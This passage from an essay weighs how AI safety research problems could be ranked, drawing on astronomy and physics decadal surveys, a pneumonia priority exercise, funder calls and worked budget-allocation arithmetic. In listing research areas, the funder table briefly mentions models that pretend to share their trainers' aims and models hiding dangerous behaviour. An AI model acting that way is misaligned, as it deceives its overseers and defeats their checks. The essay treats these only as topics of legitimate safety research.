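Like Nanda's difficulty grades, Erdős's prize amounts do not rank problems by value. Prizes work best when experts can agree that a problem has been solved. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a problem such as monitoring AI agents has no obvious point at which it is solved. A funder would have to set a measurable target, which researchers might meet without solving the problem.

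### Cost overruns, caution and large projects

Large scientific projects can cost far more than their supporters first expect, and a mistake about cost can reverse a ranking. Suppose LUVOIR-B produced 100 units of scientific benefit. At $9 billion, the middle of the NASA team's estimated range, it would yield about 11 units per billion dollars. At the contractor's estimate of $17 billion, it would yield about 6. A project yielding 8 units per billion would rank below LUVOIR-B on the first estimate and above it on the second.

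Congress responded to this problem in 2008 by requiring independent cost estimates in decadal surveys wherever possible, according to the National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023). But the National Academies describe the estimates as broad guidance, and for ground projects the contractor left out operating costs.

The 2021 astronomy survey therefore proposed spending more on design before committing to construction. Robert Kennicutt, one of its two chairs, argued that this would bring better value for money and lower risk, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Decadal Survey Urges New Approach to Flagship Astrophysics Missions* reported. This is plausible, because a review can stop a bad project while it is still cheap to do so. But the early work also costs money, and it can create a group of people who depend on the project's approval.

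Ranking exercises may also favour large projects, which have bigger teams to argue for them. The $11 billion telescope costs about as much as seven of the smaller missions recommended in the same survey, which are capped at $1.5 billion each. The astronomers protected smaller work by giving it a separate category, and the physicists proposed a new programme for small experiments. The physicists also left out some large projects, partly to make room for theory, computing and instruments, which they considered underfunded. Separate budgets protect small projects but make it easier to avoid asking whether each budget is the right size.

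Critics also call such plans too conservative. The physics panel put existing projects first, and the astronomers' instructions excluded four projects already under construction from new recommendations. Finishing a project can still be the best use of money. If 80 percent of a facility's cost is already spent, the remaining 20 percent buys the whole benefit. The case for finishing is weaker for a line of AI safety research, since its early results may remain useful even if the researchers stop.

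The preference for mature proposals is harder to defend, because a new idea rarely has a reliable cost estimate. The physicists responded by paying for early research on promising ideas and asking for another panel later in the decade to decide on colliders. Health exercises face a similar problem, because the experts who score whether a question is answerable have made their careers in the subject and may prefer questions that suit methods they already use. Organisers can counteract this by telling scorers at the start that investors will accept risk.

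### What the ranking fields have in common

Four conditions make it easier to produce a ranking in astronomy and particle physics. The table shows whether AI safety and the health research exercise on pneumonia also meet them.

| Condition | Astronomy | Particle physics | Childhood pneumonia | Machine-learning safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sponsor requests an order | Yes | Yes | No specific funding | Not evident in the nine surveys |
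| A known budget | Yes | Two scenarios | Not needed for the score | No shared budget |
| A closed list with costs | Yes, for large projects | Yes, for large projects | Closed list, no costs in the score | Closed lists in two polls; effort estimates in one |
| Members accept the result | Committee consensus | Panel consensus and an outside vote | Experts score separately | Possible in polls; harder in co-written surveys |

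The pneumonia exercise shows that a field can rank its questions with only one of the four conditions fully in place. It had a closed list of questions, but the list did not include costs. A fixed budget and cost estimates matter when a funder must decide how much research to fund, but they are not necessary for deciding which question should come first.

The number of participants does not fully explain why safety surveys are unranked either. The 45 health experts avoided voting cycles by scoring questions separately. Astronomers and physicists had to produce joint recommendations, but thousands of researchers let a few dozen people with a clear mandate decide. By contrast, nobody had asked the participants in the Singapore conferences to accept a committee's choice between their projects.

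A sponsor's request matters most when projects are too large for researchers to pursue on their own. An astronomer who prefers X-rays cannot build an $11 billion observatory alone, so somebody must choose which telescope to build. By contrast, a doctoral student can start work on most safety problems without permission from the rest of the field. Particle physicists also treat large and small projects differently. P5 generally did not consider projects below $50 million, and recommended that small experiments compete for money from a common programme.

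By that standard, few safety problems need a national ranking. The IAPS poll was about what $10 million would achieve, which is well below the physicists' limit, and a dissertation costs far less. Secure computing facilities might be exceptions, because several groups would have to share them and experts consider them too expensive for small grants. A panel could compare a short list of such facilities and estimate their costs, leaving smaller problems to grant competitions.

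Health researchers rank even questions small enough for a single paper, probably in part because they have a ready-made method. Safety researchers could apply it to the questions in Anwar and colleagues' survey. With 200 questions and five criteria, each expert would give up to 1,000 scores, which would take about five and a half hours at 20 seconds a score. Experts could leave unfamiliar questions blank.

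The organisers would first have to choose a harm to reduce and a deadline, as the pneumonia exercise did when it aimed to reduce deaths from the disease by 2015.

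## What newcomers and funders lose without an order

Until researchers score the open questions in their field, as the pneumonia experts did, newcomers and funders must choose among them in other ways. Survey authors mostly advise newcomers to follow their interests. Staff at large funders draw up their own priorities, and the funders publish only some of these.

### Choosing by interest

Anwar and colleagues wrote their survey mainly to help junior researchers and people new to the area find a promising direction. They suggest reading the introduction, browsing the openings of the three categories and their summary tables, and then going to any section that interests the reader. A student who does this and settles on one challenge has about 11 questions to compare instead of more than 200. At ten minutes a question, comparing them takes about two hours instead of 33.

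The student may miss a much better question elsewhere. Suppose the values of the 200 questions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and every challenge contains a similar mix. If the student could always recognise the most valuable question, the best of the 11 in one challenge would be worth about 82, and the best of all 200 about 105.

Newcomers can't judge nearly that well. If their estimates correlate with the true values at only 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, the question they pick will be worth about 60 on average if they compare 11 and about 66 if they compare 200, so the extra 31 hours of reading add little. An expert score with a correlation of 0.6 would lead them to a question worth about 83. On these assumptions, a newcomer loses more by lacking expert guidance than by reading only one challenge. It is uncertain whether experts could reach 0.6,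 given how little the reviewers of medical grants agreed with one another.

The figures also hold only if every question suits the student equally well. Students who choose by interest are more likely to find a question that suits them, and this can outweigh a large gap in value. A student should prefer their own choice, worth 60, to the experts' choice, worth 83, if they would get about 40 percent more done on it. This is plausible for someone who already knows the relevant mathematics, or who would probably abandon a project they found dull, since a 90 percent chance of finishing is 50 percent higher than a 60 percent chance. But students can make this comparison only if the experts publish scores as well as an order.

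Students who choose problems for themselves make different mistakes from one another. If 50 students follow a ranking that underrates some problem, probably none of them will work on it. Students who rely on their own judgement are each more likely to choose badly, but a few may pick the underrated problem.

This variety is smaller than it looks, because people become interested in things they have already heard about. A student who has read news stories about jailbreaks will probably find that challenge inviting, but the one on whether systems that are safe alone stay safe in groups may mean nothing to them. Anwar and colleagues summarise all 18 challenges in the same format, which introduces the unfamiliar ones to students who browse the summaries, but not to students who go straight to a familiar heading.

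### A popular problem as a first project

Beginners who drift towards popular work may not be making a mistake. The researchers who scored 12 problems with dots in 2021 remark that popular problems may suit newcomers better. They give no evidence for this, but a simple example shows when it would hold.

Suppose success on a popular problem is worth 2 and success on a neglected one is worth 6. A beginner has a 40 percent chance of success on the popular problem and a 10 percent chance on the neglected one, so the expected values are 0.8 and 0.6. If the student does two projects, and starting with the popular problem raises their chance on the neglected one to 30 percent, the two together are worth 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. If the student instead works on the neglected problem both times, and their chance rises to 20 percent on the second attempt, the total is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8.

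The advice fails if the skills don't transfer. If the student still has a 10 percent chance on the neglected problem after working on the popular one, the total is 1.4, and starting with the neglected problem would have been better. The advice also depends on the student moving on, which is harder once they have a supervisor, a reputation and a network in the popular area.

A ranking by marginal value would be a poor guide to choosing a first project unless it also covered what the work teaches. Critch tried to cover this by scoring educational value separately from helpfulness, and the two sets of scores gave very different orders.

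### What is known about newcomers' choices

Published advice to newcomers differs in how much direction it gives. *Our priority research areas*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that researchers skip ahead to their own specialism. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an invitation to apply for grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, gives more guidance. It advises people new to safety to read the reasons for funding the work before the list of areas. It also encourages applicants who are hesitating between areas to avoid some and, ideally, to choose from a group of favourites. Applicants can thus follow their own interests and use the foundation's order of preference to settle close cases.

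Mentoring programmes can give newcomers an order in person. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a training placement in which newcomers work with staff of that foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy. Their tasks include interviewing outside experts and assessing in writing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grant projects. The few newcomers who take part learn to make the comparison that surveys leave to their readers.

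None of the surveys, polls or calls for proposals described so far compared people who read a ranked list with people who read an unranked one. The nearest evidence is the research on email announcements, in which readers paid extra attention to the first paper even when it was listed first by chance. This suggests that readers would respond to a ranking, but it doesn't show whether their research would improve.

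A funder could test the first part cheaply by sending half of its potential applicants an unranked list and the other half the same list with a marked top tier. If 25 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would propose work in the top tier, the funder would need about 150 applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first round of the British institute's grants drew more than 800 applications, well over the 300 or so needed. Finding out whether the marks led to better work would take several years, and reviewers would have to judge the results without knowing which list each applicant had seen.

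### Does money follow visible work?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that, without a ranking, funders, policymakers and researchers risk favouring "the most visible labs or currently prevailing research paradigms". Less publicised work that would reduce more risk could then receive too little support. They cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1968 described how famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Credit attracts money, which pays for more results, which bring more credit.

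They present this as a risk and give no figures on where safety funding has gone. Their own poll may have the same problem, because they invited mainly published authors, who are easier to find on visible topics.

Recent grants partly fit the argument. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes giving more money to groups the foundation already knows. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The second grant is more than double what Epoch received in the previous four years. Merton's pattern would lead to grants like these, but so would a funder learning which groups do good work. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing what the last few million dollars achieve at a famous group with what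 the same sum achieves at an obscure one.

Other funding decisions are evidence against the argument, because two funders leaned away from the prevailing paradigm without a published ranking to help them. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to find a model's internal features that went beyond sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. When UK AISI launched its grants, it said that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

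They could do so because they employ specialists. A funder with few staff is more likely to need somebody else's ranking of problems. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, gives rough estimates of each funder's AI safety giving and staff size. Six of its eleven funders are listed below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
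| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |

On these estimates, Coefficient Giving will spend about $14 million per member of staff in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation about $125 million. Two people can't investigate every area in which they might spend $250 million, so they must be strongly tempted to give it to well-known groups. The estimates are shaky because the Bulletin article estimates Longview's 2026 grants by doubling those made up to June, and because staff numbers may change quickly.

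Company grants can also steer research through the resources they offer. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own product, to people who study the safety of openly downloadable models. It lists research directions the company finds promising, without ranking them, and calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose". Even so, a researcher short of computing power has a reason to pick a question that Tinker can help with.

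### How two funders set their own priorities

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on the 21 research areas in its call. It grouped the areas into five clusters by subject and, unlike most survey authors, also marked its preferences.

| Mark | Meaning | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Favourite topics that the funder was especially eager to support | 8 | Tests of systems for constraining untrustworthy AI; experiments on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims |
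| None | Open to applications | 10 | Monitoring a model's internal activity; making models forget dangerous knowledge |
| Dagger | A high bar for funding | 3 | Clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI; entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems |

The daggers show why readers should be careful with a funder's order. Open Philanthropy calls it an important possibility that no current approach will be enough for superintelligent systems, yet it put a dagger on the search for new ones. It may have set a high bar because it expected most proposals on such a difficult subject to be weak, though it doesn't give its reasons in the call. A student who took the dagger to mean "unimportant" would probably be mistaken.

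Open Philanthropy also warned that its list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and wasn't meant to show which directions were objectively most important. Funders therefore face a similar problem to specialists who write surveys, but a funder openly ranks for its own purposes, and nobody has to accept the result as the field's ranking.

Open Philanthropy's stars agree with the IAPS poll in some places. Open Philanthropy starred realistic applications of interpretability but not the search for individual features inside a model, and the IAPS respondents put feature and circuit analysis 60th out of 76. The two differ on detecting hidden abilities, which came sixth in the poll, with the closest agreement of any area. Open Philanthropy did not star its nearest equivalent, testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It was running a separate call on evaluating capabilities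 at the time, which may account for part of the difference. It could not have used the poll, which appeared after applications closed in April 2025.

The call did not divide the money among the areas. An even division would have given each area about $1.9 million, and funding only the starred areas would have given each of those $5 million. Both amounts are well below the $10 million per area in the IAPS question on tractability. Open Philanthropy said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough, so the quality of proposals would decide much of how the money was divided.

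The British institute based its order entirely on the quality of proposals. It calls its subjects "priority research areas", but groups them by academic discipline and arranges them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It warns readers that a longer entry is not a sign of importance. The entries on scalable oversight and debate are long because its own teams and their collaborators had worked on those subjects.

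The ranking came later, when people applied. UK AISI judged each submission on its relevance, feasibility, originality, actionability and team, and invited 101 applicants to prepare full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in 13 of the original applications. The fund grew from more than £15 million to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant.

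A funder that can compare proposals directly has less need to rank areas, since a brilliant project in a middling area may be the best use of the money. But it can choose only among the projects that people propose. If most applicants choose familiar topics, even perfect reviewers will pick mostly familiar topics. Judging proposals one by one also takes up applicants' time. If each first submission took ten hours, the roughly 700 people who did not reach the second stage spent 7,000 hours, or about four working years. Open Philanthropy reduced this burden by asking for only 300 words at first, and its marks showed applicants in advance where they were likely to succeed.

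### How far to follow an uncertain ranking

A funder that has a ranking still has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose a foundation has $30 million for three areas whose true weights are 3, 2 and 1. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of an area's budget adds the same amount of value. With budgets in millions of dollars:

> total value = 3 × ln(budget of first area) + 2 × ln(budget of second area) + 1 × ln(budget of third area)

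The last column of the table shows what happens if the ranking is backwards, so that the area the foundation ranks first has a true weight of 1 and the area it ranks last has a true weight of 3.

| Money for the areas ranked first, second and third | Ranking right | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, $10 million, $10 million | 13.82 | 13.82 |
| $12 million, $10 million, $8 million | 14.14 | 13.33 |
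| $15 million, $10 million, $5 million | 14.34 | 12.14 |

If the weights are right, the last split is the best possible. The good done by the next dollar in an area is proportional to the area's weight divided by its budget. That ratio is 0.2 in every area (3 ÷ 15, 2 ÷ 10 and 1 ÷ 5), so moving money between areas would gain nothing.

Compared with an even split, following the ranking in full gains 0.52 if the ranking is right and loses 1.67 if it is reversed. The gain is equivalent to adding $2.7 million to an evenly split budget, and the loss to removing $7.3 million from one. The loss is larger because funding has diminishing returns, so cutting the best area from $10 million to $5 million does more harm than raising it to $15 million does good. If the ranking is either right or completely reversed, following it in full beats an even split only when the chance that it is right exceeds 76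 percent.

A less reliable ranking still has some use. If it has a 70 percent chance of being right, the full split has an expected value of 13.68, which is worse than the even split's 13.82, but the mild tilt of $12 million, $10 million and $8 million has an expected value of 13.90. The mild tilt is the best split because it divides the budget in proportion to the areas' expected weights. The area ranked first has a 70 percent chance of a weight of 3 and a 30 percent chance of a weight of 1, so its expected weight is 2.4. The other two have expected weights of 2 and 1.6. The next table applies this rule to other levels of confidence.

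| Chance that the ranking is right | Best split, in millions of dollars | Value of best split | Value of following the ranking in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10, 10, 10 | 13.82 | 13.24 |
| 60% | 11, 10, 9 | 13.84 | 13.46 |
| 70% | 12, 10, 8 | 13.90 | 13.68 |
| 80% | 13, 10, 7 | 14.00 | 13.90 |
| 90% | 14, 10, 6 | 14.14 | 14.12 |
| 100% | 15, 10, 5 | 14.34 | 14.34 |

At 70 percent, the best split is worth only about as much as an extra $400,000 on a $30 million budget, so the foundation shouldn't pay more than that for the ranking.

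But a complete reversal is a harsh assumption. Experts seem able to sort research roughly but not finely, so they are more likely to swap areas that are close in rank. If the foundation follows the ranking in full and the top two areas are in the wrong order, the result is 13.93, still better than the even split. If the bottom two are in the wrong order, the result is 13.65, slightly worse than even. If these are the only possible errors and are equally likely, following the ranking in full still beats the even split on average when the exact order is right just 5 percent of the time.

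A foundation can also lose by following a correct order. Suppose the true weights are 2.2, 2 and 1.8. The order is the same as before, but the areas are nearly equal. Splitting the money into $15 million, $10 million and $5 million then yields 13.46, while an even split yields 13.82. If the middle area's weight is halfway between the other two, the uneven split is worthwhile only when the top area has at least 1.7 times the weight of the bottom one.

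A funder could treat the promise scores in the IAPS poll as weights, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't design them for that. The first-placed area scores only 1.25 times as much as the 15th, so a funder choosing among the top 15 should spread its money fairly evenly, even before accounting for the small number of raters. The first-placed area scores more than four times as much as the last, and with a gap that large it makes sense to give much more to the higher-scoring area.

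### When small sums achieve nothing

The logarithmic formula favors spreading money across areas, because it assumes the first dollars in each area do the most good. That assumption doesn't hold for some work, such as the large security projects in the IAPS poll, because a half-built secure facility protects nothing.

Suppose now that an area produces nothing unless it receives at least $12 million, and that the formula applies above that level. An even split of $30 million is then worth zero. Following the ranking in full is worth 8.12 even if the ranking is right, because only the first area gets enough. The foundation does much better by giving $15 million to each of two areas, which yields 13.54 if it chooses the best two.

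The foundation therefore has to leave one area out, which makes a ranking far more useful. If it picked two areas at random, it would get 10.83 on average. If it funded the top two in a ranking that was right 70 percent of the time and otherwise reversed, it would average 11.92. The ranking adds 1.08, compared with 0.08 when there was no minimum. Any such ranking that is right more than half of the time does better on average than picking at random.

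If the minimum is lower, at $8 million per area, the mild tilt works as before. But a split of $15 million, $10 million and $5 million wastes the third area's money, because $5 million is below the minimum. That split yields 12.73, less than an even split, even though the order is correct.

Most safety research probably doesn't require very large grants. The British institute funded 60 projects at an average of £450,000, and many single projects can start on less. Funders can also separate large projects from small ones. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to more than $5 million. A ranking is most useful in the upper tier, where a funder can afford only a few projects.

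Few people can write three dissertations at once, so a student can't hedge across areas as a foundation can. Even a weak ranking should therefore influence a student's choice, but not by much. If the ranking is right 70 percent of the time, the expected weights of the three areas are again 2.4, 2 and 1.6, so a student who would be 20 percent more productive in the second area than in the first does equally well in either. If the ranking were certain, with weights of 3 and 2, the student would have to be 50 percent more productive in the second area for the two to be equal.

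### Priorities that stay private

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), says it committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It recently approved a $160 million grant, four times the planned size of its whole 2025 call, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation.

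According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the foundation accounted for about 70 percent of the money given by the listed funders in 2025 and will account for a little over half in 2026. The Bulletin leaves out governments and counts some money twice. Its author adds that the foundation usually finds grants through its own research instead of through applications, and does not know how much the foundation gives to AI safety in unpublished grants. An applicant who wants to know what the largest funder values has to infer much of it from the foundation's public grants. This encourages the drift O'Brien and colleagues worry about, since applicants will copy whatever received money last time.

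Other funders need the same information. In the earlier example, with three areas weighted 3, 2 and 1, suppose that one funder controls $21 million of the $30 million and follows a reversed ranking, giving the areas $3.5 million, $7 million and $10.5 million. If the smaller funders can't see this and split their $9 million evenly, the total value is 12.82. If they can see it and know the true weights, they can put $8.2 million into the first area and $0.8 million into the second, which raises the total to 13.84. Knowing the large funder's allocation lets the smaller funders recover most of the lost value, but only if they judge the areas better than it does.

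When a funder keeps its priorities private, outsiders also can't criticise them before the money goes out. Coefficient Giving has shortened its procedures, and a typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved a first grant of $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on safety. Quick decisions may be right if powerful systems are close, as the foundation fears, but with fewer people inside the foundation to notice a mistake, it is more useful for outsiders to see the reasoning.

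Funders have good reasons to keep some judgements private. Staff can assess a laboratory more frankly if its director won't read the assessment, and a funder that publishes detailed preferences will receive proposals that repeat its own phrases. These reasons apply much more to judgements of individual applicants than to judgements of research areas. A funder could publish its scores for areas, each with a date and a sentence of explanation, and keep its opinions of applicants private. Open Philanthropy took a step in that direction with its stars and daggers, and it has not since complained of any harm from them.
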